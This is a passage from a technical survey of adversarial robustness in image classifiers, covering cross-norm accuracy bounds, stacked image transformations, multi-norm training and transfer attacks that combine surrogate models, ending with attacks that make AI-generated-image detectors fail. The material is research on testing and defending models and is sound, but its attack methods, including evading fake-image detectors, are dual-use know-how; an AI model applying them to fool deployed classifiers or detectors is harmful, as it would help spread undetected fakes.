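The same CIFAR-10 model is 62.7% accurate under ℓ2 changes and 66.7% accurate under ℓ∞ changes, so it fails on 37.3% and 33.3% of images. Its accuracy against an attacker who may use either norm is therefore between 29.4%, if no image fails under both, and 62.7%, if every image that fails under ℓ∞ also fails under ℓ2.

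Accounting for clean accuracy narrows the range a little, since a picture that the model misclassifies unaltered fails under every attack. If clean accuracy is A, the lower bound becomes A − Σ(A − RA_k). In the example, a clean accuracy of 90% would raise the lower bound from 29.4% to 39.4%. Adding more kinds of change widens the range again. Three attacks that each leave 60% accuracy could together cause the model to misclassify every picture.

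The upper bound is more reliable than the lower one. Each measured figure may be too high, because an attack may have missed a change that would fool the model. The true union figure still can't exceed the lowest measured figure, but it can fall below the lower bound, which describes only the attacks that the tester ran. To measure the union figure directly, a tester has to keep each attack's result for each picture and count the pictures that survived every attack. This takes no extra runs of the model.

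### From one norm to another

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models under every norm, whatever norm their makers had trained them on. These are robust accuracies under the 12,000-query ensembles at the usual budgets, with each model named after the researcher under whom the study lists it:

| Model | Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
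| Rade, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Rade, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Jiang, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Zhong, CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Chen, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 8.1% | 4.8% | 45.3% |
| Debenedetti, ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 36.1% | 25.6% | 46.1% |

In some cases AutoAttack gives slightly higher figures, such as 9.1% for Gowal's model under ℓ1 and 6.5% for Chen's under ℓ2.

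Rade's two models are the cleanest comparison, because both are ResNet-18s from the same team. Training against ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ attacks lowers accuracy by 13.4 points under ℓ∞ but raises it by 11.8 under ℓ2 and 39.2 under ℓ1. The upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who can use all three norms rises from 4.4% to 43.6%.

The training norm doesn't fully determine how well robustness carries over, though. Chen's and Debenedetti's ImageNet models were both trained with ℓ∞ attacks, and they score within a point of each other under ℓ∞, but they are 21 points apart under ℓ2 and 28 points apart under ℓ1. A team that compared only their ℓ∞ scores would see almost no reason to prefer either.

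Maini's model was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but Rade's ℓ2-trained model beats it under all three norms, and Jiang's ℓ1-trained model beats it under two and is 0.3 points behind under the third. Training on all three norms therefore doesn't guarantee a better result under any of them. The comparison doesn't show that such training is useless, though, because the models come from different teams.

The shapes of the budgets explain some of the pattern. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image from zero to full brightness. The attacks used in adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 change each value by at most about 3% of its range.

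The ℓ2 budget is also looser on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, relative to each dataset's usual ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change about 63 values, or 2% of the image, by exactly twice the ℓ∞ limit. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a budget of 3.0 allows about 9,100 such changes, or 6% of the image. This may partly explain why ℓ∞ training carries over to ℓ2 so much better for the CIFAR-10 models than for Chen's.

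### Are the budgets of different norms comparable?

That last calculation also raises an objection to the whole comparison, because nobody has shown that an ℓ1 budget of 12 is the same size as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the ℓ1 budget is harsher, the fall from 66.7% to 7.8% reflects the choice of units more than the model.

Gowal's model leads Jiang's by 31 points under ℓ∞ and trails it by 44 under ℓ1. A harsher ℓ1 budget would explain why the accuracy of Gowal's model falls, but not why that of Jiang's rises from 35.7% under ℓ∞ to 51.7% under ℓ1, which also shows that a network can withstand these ℓ1 attacks on half the pictures. The reversal doesn't depend on the chosen budgets either. On the defence optimality index, which covers the whole curve, Gowal's model ranks 1st of 20 under ℓ∞, 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Maini's ranks 2nd under ℓ0, 3rd under ℓ1, 7th under ℓ2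 and 15th under ℓ∞.

There is also the practical reply that whoever deploys a model can't choose the attacker's norm. A model does therefore need some robustness under each norm, but how much budget to allow in each depends on what people would notice and what the attacker can change.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, dealt with the problem by calibration. For each attack A and size ε, they trained models against that attack and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached, which they call the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. They then picked six sizes per attack so that the ATA values roughly matched those for ℓ∞, and scored a model M by

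$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

If a model's six accuracies sum to 210 and the specialists' sum to 420, the model scores 50. The score compares the model with what a defender who knew the attack in advance could have achieved. A "large" image change is then one that is hard to defend against, which is not the same as a visible one, but this definition does make snow and noise roughly comparable.

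### Changes that nobody trained against

Kang and colleagues averaged this score over six attacks that they asked defenders not to train on. One is ℓ1 noise. "Elastic" warps the picture, and "JPEG" alters the coefficients that the file format stores. "Fog", "snow" and "Gabor" (a striped noise texture) cover parts of the picture. In each case the attacker uses gradients to choose the details, such as how bright each snowflake is. The models were ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes:

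| Training (budgets on a 0–255 scale) | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average over the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training against noise clearly improves robustness to image changes that look nothing like noise, but past a point, more of it reduces that robustness. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 increases the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the average score over the other attacks by about 5. All these scores probably overstate robustness, because every attack had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

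In the revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) changed the set of attacks and tested full ImageNet models. They wrote each change as a function A(x, δ) of the picture x and some hidden settings δ, and ran PGD on the settings instead of the pixels. Their eight core attacks keep JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor and add four. "Wood" overlays rings, "glitch" shifts the colour channels in horizontal bars, and "kaleidoscope" lays coloured polygons over the picture. "Pixel" averages the colour within blocks, and is the closest of the eight to blur. The researchers checked with human participants that the pictures stayed recognisable at the attack sizes used.

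Their headline score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The lowest of the eight is more useful here, since it caps the union:

| Model | PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
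| ConvNeXt-B, ℓ∞-trained | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-B, ℓ∞-trained | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, standard | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |

The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B's accuracy is more than 55 points lower on coloured polygons than under ℓ∞ noise. Robustness to other changes doesn't guarantee ℓ∞ robustness either. A large standard ConvNeXt-V2 comes within about three points of ConvNeXt-B on the average of eight attacks but has no ℓ∞ robustness. DINOv2 scores highest on both summary columns, despite having no adversarial training. This result calls for some caution because Kaufmann and colleagues used only PGD, which can overestimate a model's robustness when its gradients don't guide the attack well.

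They also recommend ℓ2 training over ℓ∞ training, since it gives the ResNet-50 an average of 13.9% instead of 10.0%. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2-trained model keeps 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, their averages are 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

The broadest test of this kind, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. The types include ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, colour shifts, small movements of individual pixels, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks and changes limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. As in the work by Kang and colleagues, a model's accuracy is divided by that of a specialist, here a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has 60%.

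The best average score over the 180 attacks is 67.76. A model's worst-case score is its lowest on any one attack, and the best of these is 3.30. Because no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, even that model is at most 3.3% accurate against its worst attack, well below the 10% expected from random guessing. Attacks that move pixels around are the hardest, and no model averages above 38.48 against elastic warping. In the networks that Dai and colleagues trained themselves, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and elastic warping caused the drop.

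Their worst case uses the single most damaging attack for each model, not the union of all attacks. It ignores the pictures that only other attacks break, so an attacker who chose the best attack for each picture would do at least as well. Neither their nine types nor the eight core attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues include a sticker-like patch with unlimited contrast, so a good score on either benchmark doesn't show that a model can resist one.

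*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) is consistent with the cross-norm results of Scionis and colleagues. It reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several kinds of change. For Gowal's model in the table above, the gap between average and lowest robustness across the three norms is 38 points.

### Stacking changes on one picture

An attacker who stacks several changes on one picture has to choose both their strengths and their order.

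Hsiung and colleagues use a small version of PGD to search for the strength of each change. Each change has one adjustable number, such as a rotation angle or a contrast multiplier, that must stay within a permitted range. In their tests, the attack takes ten steps on each number.

Order is harder, because there is no gradient for swapping two steps. With six changes there are 720 orders. Their solution is to blur the choice:

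1. A table holds one weight for each change at each position in the sequence. Every row and every column sums to 1.
2. The attack builds a blended picture. If brightness has a weight of 0.7 in first place and contrast 0.3, the first stage is 70% of the brightened picture plus 30% of the contrast-adjusted one. Later stages work on that blend in the same way.
3. The loss on the blended picture has a gradient with respect to the weights, so the attack can raise the weights that do most damage. It then rescales the rows and columns until they sum to 1 again.
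4. An assignment algorithm turns the weights back into a definite order, with one change per position.

Mao and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for sequences of attacks. Each attack in a sequence has one of eight strengths and one of eight iteration counts, so six ℓ∞ attacks plus the option of doing nothing give about 90 million sequences of length three. The algorithm scores sequences by the errors they cause and the computation they use. On one CIFAR-10 model, the sequence it found lowered robust accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 52.09% for the best of 100 random sequences.

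For three ImageNet ResNet-50s, Hsiung and colleagues added one change at a time:

| Changes on each picture | Standard | ℓ∞-trained | Trained on stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The same and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| The same and ℓ∞ noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

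The ℓ∞-trained model does worse than the standard one in every row except the last. Its lower clean accuracy does not fully explain this, because after five changes it keeps 14% of that accuracy, while the standard model keeps 28%. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, at 21.3% against 44.2%. In these models, ℓ∞ robustness came with less robustness to changes of colour and angle.

The newest stacked attacks use an image generator. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) have a language model describe possible edits, such as a new background, different weather or another surface material. An image editor makes each edit, and the classifier's scores show how close the classifier is to an error. The method starts with the most damaging edit, adds the others one at a time and keeps each one only if it increases the damage. It can query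 the classifier up to 100 times per picture.

This attack fooled eight ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and two adversarially trained models, more often than four earlier black-box attacks did. The comparison favours it because it is allowed to repaint the whole scene, while attacks like the earlier ones mostly make only small pixel changes. A language model also judges whether the edited picture still shows the same object, and any mistake it makes would count as the classifier's error.

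### A new weakness, or just a bigger change?

Hsiung and colleagues give every change its full budget, so the larger total change to the image may account for much of the fall from 50.9% to 21.1% as changes are added. Noise alone already reduces a standard model's accuracy to zero, so combining changes does not explain that model's 0.0% in the last row.

A shared budget, of the kind that Tramèr and Boneh used, would separate the effect of combining changes from the effect of size. The attacker may spend everything on one change or divide it, so a shared-budget stack is at least as strong as the union and no stronger than a full-budget stack:

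$$\text{RA}_{\cup}-\text{RA}_{\text{full}}=(\text{RA}_{\cup}-\text{RA}_{\text{shared}})+(\text{RA}_{\text{shared}}-\text{RA}_{\text{full}})$$

The first bracket is what combining adds at a fixed total, and the second is what the extra size adds.

Mao and colleagues' results suggest that removing the overall limit on image change can make a sequence of attacks much stronger. When they clipped the accumulated change to one overall ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget after every step, their sequences beat AutoAttack by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.3 points on ImageNet. With no overall limit, two defences for telling birds from bicycles went from nearly 100% accuracy against each attack alone to around zero against a sequence. The unrestricted sequence that they publish applies fog at full strength twice and then adds noise of up to 16/255. They attribute the collapse to the defences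 overfitting to the single attacks. That may be right, but applying fog twice also makes the image foggier, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each explanation contributes.

The order in which the changes are applied gives better evidence that combinations matter in themselves, because reordering the changes doesn't alter the range allowed for each one. With all six changes applied to CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 had 10.8% accuracy when the order was random and 3.7% when it was chosen by search. The model trained on stacked changes had 30.0% and 18.8%. Part of the difference may come from the search trying more than one order, which a tester could imitate by drawing several orders at random and counting the attack as successful if any of them works.

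Stacked tests also rank models differently from AutoAttack, though the evidence is thin. Across the top ten ℓ∞ models on RobustBench, Hsiung and colleagues found that AutoAttack's rankings had a correlation of only 0.36 with those from their random-order test and 0.38 with those from their searched-order test. But the two stacked tests agreed even less with each other, with a correlation of 0.16, and with only ten models, much of the disagreement could be noise.

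Stacking attacks at full budget is still a fair security test, because a real attacker can both rotate and tint an image. What matters to the attacker is that the image stays recognizable as what it shows, and the sum of the budgets only roughly measures that.

### Training against several kinds of change

Training against two attacks at once did little to broaden robustness in experiments by Kang and colleagues. At each step, they attacked the training image in two ways and trained the model on whichever version had the higher loss. Adding ℓ∞ to ℓ2 doubled the computation and raised the best average over unforeseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9. Pairing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 gave a worse model than training on ℓ1 alone at the same size.

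MultiRobustBench reports slightly more encouraging results. The model with the highest average score (67.76) was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with extra data. A model trained on ℓ2 alone with a million synthetic images came second (65.44), and the three-norm model without the extra data came third (63.54). On this evidence, more data helps about as much as more norms. Neither fixes the worst case. When Dai and colleagues added synthetic images to their own training, the average score improved but the worst-case score stayed about the same.

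Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger benefit for the same three-norm method, from 21.4% to 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. The 21.4% is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, where networks of the same design score 45.8% with ℓ2 training alone and 41.5% with ℓ∞ training alone. The three-norm method improves on those scores by 5 to 10 points.

Training on stacked changes gives the clearest gain in robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy and takes a lot of computation. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust model on images with stacked changes, because training from scratch was unstable. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under the five colour and geometry changes from 21.3% to 66.0%, and under all six changes from 3.7% to 18.8%. Clean accuracy, which ℓ∞ training had already lowered by 8 points, fell from 87.0% to 82.3%. Fine-tuning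 took 16 hours on eight V100 graphics processors when the changes were applied in random order. Searching for the order took 28 hours and added another 3 points under all six changes. The ImageNet model took about three days on 64 processors.

These gains were measured against the same six changes that the model trained on, so they are little evidence of robustness to a seventh. One response is to update the model as new attacks appear rather than try to anticipate them all. Talluri points to 2025 work by Dai and co-workers that adds attacks to the training one after another and penalises large shifts in the logits, so that the model stays robust to the earlier attacks. This helps someone who downloads a finished model only if its makers keep releasing new versions.

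## Do attack images made on some models fool others?

Attack images made on one model often fool another, but how often depends mainly on how similar the two models are. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) made attack images on a standard WideResNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and tested them on two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks tested, changed the standard ResNet-50's answer on 90% of images and the adversarially trained one's on 3%.

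### Measuring transfer

The attacker makes each picture on a surrogate s and tries it on a target t. The transfer success rate is the share of the target's correct answers that the attack turns into errors:

$$T_{s\to t}=\frac{\#\{i:\ f_t(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_t(x_i^{(s)})\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i:\ f_t(x_i)=y_i\}}$$

Here x_i^(s) is image i after the attack on s. A transfer matrix is a table with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns, and its diagonal holds the white-box results. The matrix need not be symmetric, since attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the other direction.

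Studies define success differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. If a target classifies 80% of unaltered pictures correctly and the attack makes it misclassify one in ten of those, the formula above gives 10%. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, count every wrong answer after the attack, including errors the target would have made anyway. Their method would give 28%. Djilani and colleagues count every changed answer, and studies of targeted attacks count only answers that match the attacker's chosen class.

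### Why an attack on one model works on another

One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one boundary often crosses the other. Gradients make this precise for small changes. If the attacker moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_t\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_t\|\cos\theta$$

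where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack on the target itself has a cosine of 1. With a cosine of 0.1, the transferred attack has a tenth of the effect and needs ten times the budget to make up for it. The estimate holds only while the slope stays roughly constant, so a smooth loss surface helps too. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier research that supports both conditions.

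The other main explanation is that networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same non-robust features, which are faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. An attack that alters these patterns misleads every network that relies on them. Ilyas and co-workers provided the best-known evidence in 2019. They altered training pictures until a network mistook, say, dogs for cats, labelled those pictures "cat" and trained a new network on them. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance. The attacks must therefore have added patterns that also predict the new label in ordinary pictures.

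The two explanations are compatible, because networks that rely on the same patterns will tend to have similar boundaries.

To find something specific that networks share, Liang and Pun attacked each picture on ten classifiers, averaged the ten changes and compared the average with the picture's fine detail, extracted with an edge filter. With one classifier, the cosine between the change and the detail was close to zero. With ten, its size rose to about 0.2, and the changes tended to cancel the detail. Two independent random vectors with as many entries would typically give about 0.003. Sharpening the pictures before the attack, which strengthens the detail, reduced the success of untargeted transfer attacks by 12.7% on average. Fine detail therefore matters, but a cosine of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the average change's squared length, so most of what the networks share remains unexplained.

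Much of the evidence for these theories is also old. Djilani and colleagues list ten explanations of transfer and the experiments behind them. None of those experiments targeted a transformer, and five included no defended target.

In *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute failed transfer between models to differences in their decision boundaries and in how they represent the image internally.

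### Attacking several surrogates together

An attacker with M surrogates has to combine them into one loss. Let p_m be the probability that surrogate m gives the correct class, and z_m its logits. The attacker can average the losses, the probabilities or the logits:

$$L_{\text{loss}}=-\frac1M\sum_m\log p_m$$

$$L_{\text{prob}}=-\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{logit}}=-\log\,\text{softmax}\Big(\frac1M\sum_m z_m\Big)_y$$

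Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The choice affects which surrogate the attack works on hardest. Suppose there are two classes, and one surrogate is 99% sure of the correct class while the other is undecided at 50%. This is how fast each loss rises as a surrogate's lead for the correct class shrinks:

| What the attacker averages | Surrogate at 99% | Surrogate at 50% |
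|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Probabilities | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Logits | 0.046 | 0.046 |

Averaging the two surrogates' losses focuses the attack almost entirely on the one that is already uncertain. Averaging their logits targets both equally, although a surrogate with logits on a larger scale can then dominate.

The surrogates' gradients may also conflict. Take a picture with three pixels:

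| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A's gradient | +4 | +2 | −1 |
| Surrogate B's gradient | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Average | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |

If each pixel moves by one unit in the direction of A's gradient, A's loss rises by 7 but B's falls by 1. Following B's gradient raises B's loss by 7 and lowers A's by 3. Following the average of the two gradients raises all three pixels, and both losses go up by 5. The averaged attack is weaker on each surrogate than an attack on that surrogate alone, but it raises the loss of both.

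Averaging can also fail. If A's gradient were ten times as large, the average would have the same signs as A's gradient, and B's loss would fall as if the attacker had ignored B.

A direction that raises the loss of several models is more likely to raise the loss of an unseen one because averaging the models' gradients cancels their peculiarities, much as it cancels the noise in a randomised model's gradients. Suppose that each model's gradient for a pixel is the sum of a part of 0.1 shared by all models, including the unseen one, and a private part that varies between models with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient has the same sign as the shared part 54% of the time with one surrogate and 79% of the time when averaged over 64.

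*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares attacking several surrogates at once to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the target as a new case. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relate it to learning-theory bounds on how well a model generalises. The comparison also suggests that averaging over surrogates will work less well if they all come from one family. Their peculiarities are then similar and don't cancel, so the attack may work well on another model in that family but poorly on others.

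### From plain averaging to HEAT

Yanpei Liu and co-workers attacked several models at once in 2017. A year later, Dong and co-workers added momentum, which accumulates gradients over the steps of the attack:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k)\|_1}$$

With μ = 0.9, a gradient component that stays the same at every step builds up to ten times its size, while one that changes sign at every step settles at about half its size. The attack therefore follows persistent directions rather than details of the loss surface around one point.

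Later methods changed how the surrogates are combined. AdaEA, from *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, adjusts the weight of each surrogate as the attack runs. The common weakness attack (CWA) tries to find a picture that lies close to a good solution for every surrogate. In its targeted form, it minimises

$$\frac1M\sum_m\Big[L(f_m(p_m),y)+\tfrac12(x-p_m)^{\top}H_m(x-p_m)\Big]$$

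where y is the class the attacker wants, p_m is the nearest picture that works best on surrogate m, and H_m describes how sharply that surrogate's loss curves there. Doubling the distance between x and p_m quadruples the penalty, and halving the curvature halves it. The attack therefore favours flat regions where the surrogates' best solutions lie close together.

Liu and colleagues tested up to 30 surrogates and found that as the number grew, the gradients in the plain momentum attack increasingly cancelled out, until the combined gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. CWA avoided this problem.

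Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability*, introduced a method called HEAT:

1. It computes each surrogate's gradient and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the directions they share.
2. It moves the picture along a combination of those directions and computes the gradients again at the new point.
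3. It weights each surrogate by how well an attack on that surrogate alone fools the others, by its loss at the new point and by how its gradient lines up with the others'.

Ma and colleagues attacked two small convolutional networks and two small transformers together at 8/255 and tested the resulting images on eight other models. SVRE, listed in the table, is an earlier method that reduces the variation between surrogates' gradients.

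| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 18.4% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| SVRE | 25.7% | 23.8% | 60.5% |
| AdaEA | 38.3% | 32.3% | 59.7% |
| HEAT | 44.1% | 40.3% | 63.1% |

HEAT is the best method in each column, but on CIFAR-10, adding momentum to the plain average helps about as much as switching to HEAT. With momentum, HEAT leads SVRE by less than three points.

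*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that most of the gains came from the surrogates' similarity to the target rather than the design of the algorithm. When the surrogates were poorly matched to the target, the specialised methods did worse than the simple baselines. HEAT's results come from only a few sets of surrogates, so they don't show that its advantage would hold in such a test.

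### Transfer between model families

Ma and colleagues also varied the surrogates. These are average success rates on three convolutional networks and three transformers for CIFAR-10:

| Surrogates | Plain average → convolutional | Plain average → transformer | HEAT → convolutional | HEAT → transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception v3 | 11.3% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny | 32.8% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 58.2% |
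| All four | 17.4% | 10.0% | 35.8% | 47.0% |

Attack images made on the two convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers. Transfer in the opposite direction worked much better, and images made on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than images made on convolutional networks did.

With plain averaging, adding the two convolutional networks to the two transformers cut the attack success rate on transformers from 43.7% to 10.0%. The convolutional networks' gradients may have dominated the average, as A's did in the three-pixel example, but the study did not test this. HEAT recovered most of the loss. Even with HEAT, the mixed set beat the transformers alone only on convolutional targets, by just two percentage points.

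This casts some doubt on the idea that a varied set of surrogates is always better. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that differences between surrogates' changes are a neglected source of transfer, especially between unlike models. A mixed set is a sensible choice for an attacker who doesn't know the target's family. But Ma and colleagues' figures suggest that its value depends on how the attack combines the gradients, and Brau and colleagues found that success fell sharply when surrogates and target came from different families.

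Adding a model closely related to the target helps more reliably. When Ma and colleagues added a third convolutional network, BiT-50, to the first two, plain averaging gained nearly 8 points on each of two other convolutional designs and 18 points on BiT-101, a larger version of BiT-50.

### Large budgets, weak targets and robust ones

Transfer attacks have looked stronger than they are because many studies tested them under easy conditions. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) called for more thorough tests and a common benchmark. Djilani and colleagues criticise the use of large perturbation budgets, small architectures and undefended targets. A budget of 16/255, common in this literature, is four times the usual ImageNet budget.

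The choice of pictures can also distort results. Suppose a target classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and a study keeps only the 60 that every other model in the comparison also gets right. The 20 discarded pictures are probably harder and closer to a decision boundary, so the attack's success rate on the remaining 60 may be lower than it would be on all 80. The rate also depends on which models are in the study, because adding one inaccurate model removes pictures from every model's test.

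Adversarially trained targets make the largest difference. Djilani and colleagues tested several at 4/255, mostly with standard surrogates:

| Target | AutoAttack, white-box | LGV | BASES, with ten surrogates and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

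BASES also queries the target model and uses its outputs to reweight the surrogates, but its success rate on these models was still at most about a fifteenth of AutoAttack's. If transfer attacks fail on a model, that is therefore little evidence that it would withstand white-box attacks.

Attacks on robust models succeed more often when the surrogates are robust too. When Djilani and colleagues used robust surrogates, BASES' success on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, and the average gain across attacks and robust targets was 6.4 points. On a standard ResNet-50, robust surrogates did 35 points worse on average than standard ones. This fits the non-robust-feature explanation, since adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint patterns that standard networks share. Attackers can download the robust models that defenders publish and use them as surrogates.

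A model's robustness ranking under white-box attacks doesn't always match its ranking under transfer attacks. The mixed ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L network ranks second in the study under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than older adversarially trained networks with much lower AutoAttack scores. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because its standard half resembles the attacker's surrogate models.

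### How much do more surrogates help?

Liu and colleagues attacked between 1 and 64 standard models together and tried the pictures on seven others, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 pictures. Success followed

$$\text{success}=\alpha\log M+C$$

so each doubling of the number of surrogates M adds the same amount. If one surrogate gives 10% and each doubling adds 8 points, two surrogates give 18% and 64 give 58%. The last 8 points take 32 extra models, as many as the attacker needed for everything before them. The rule must also break down eventually, because success can't exceed 100%.

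The pattern held for untargeted attacks and for several defended models. Using more surrogates raised success by over 20% on two adversarially trained networks, but both were trained with early methods much weaker than those behind the current RobustBench leaders.

The theory in the same work gives weaker support than the measurements. It predicts that the target loss exceeds its best possible value by about D/(2M), where D is the number of values in the picture and M is the number of surrogates. For a 224 × 224 colour picture and 64 surrogates, the predicted excess is 1,176, but the measured losses usually lie between 0 and 10. The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one population, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true of public ImageNet models.

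*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, found a similar benefit for an attacker who can also query the target. Targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 succeeded more often with 10 surrogates than with 4, and almost always with 20, within 50 queries. Brau and colleagues question how much the query feedback contributes. In their tests, an attacker who only checked whether each attempt had worked did better than one who used the target's responses to adjust the surrogates' weights.

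### Fooling a detector outside the ensemble

Detectors of AI-generated pictures are a natural test of transfer, because someone spreading a fake usually doesn't know which detector a website uses. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors by altering both real and generated pictures.

They measured success by the relative drop in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated picture higher than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the detector scores every real picture higher than every generated one. A fall from 0.99 to 0.13 is a relative drop of 87%. A drop of about 50% already reduces a near-perfect detector to guessing, so these percentages are not the share of pictures that fooled the detector.

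The table gives the relative drop at 16/255 for five of the seven detectors. The last row shows leave-one-out results, where each detector is tested on images made by attacking the other six together.

| Attack made on | Ojha (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | Corvi (ResNet) | Wang (ResNet) | Cavia (small patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojha | 100.0% | 92.4% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |
| Koutlis | 77.6% | 93.7% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |
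| Corvi | 9.9% | 41.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 59.4% |
| Wang | 7.3% | 35.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 56.5% |
| Cavia | 4.3% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 100.0% |
| The six others | 86.5% | 94.3% | 87.0% | 73.5% | 54.7% |

Attack images made on a single model work well against models in the same family but often have little effect on others. Images made to fool the two CLIP-based detectors hardly affected the two ResNet-based ones, so the strong transfer from transformers to convolutional networks in Ma and colleagues' experiment is not a general rule.

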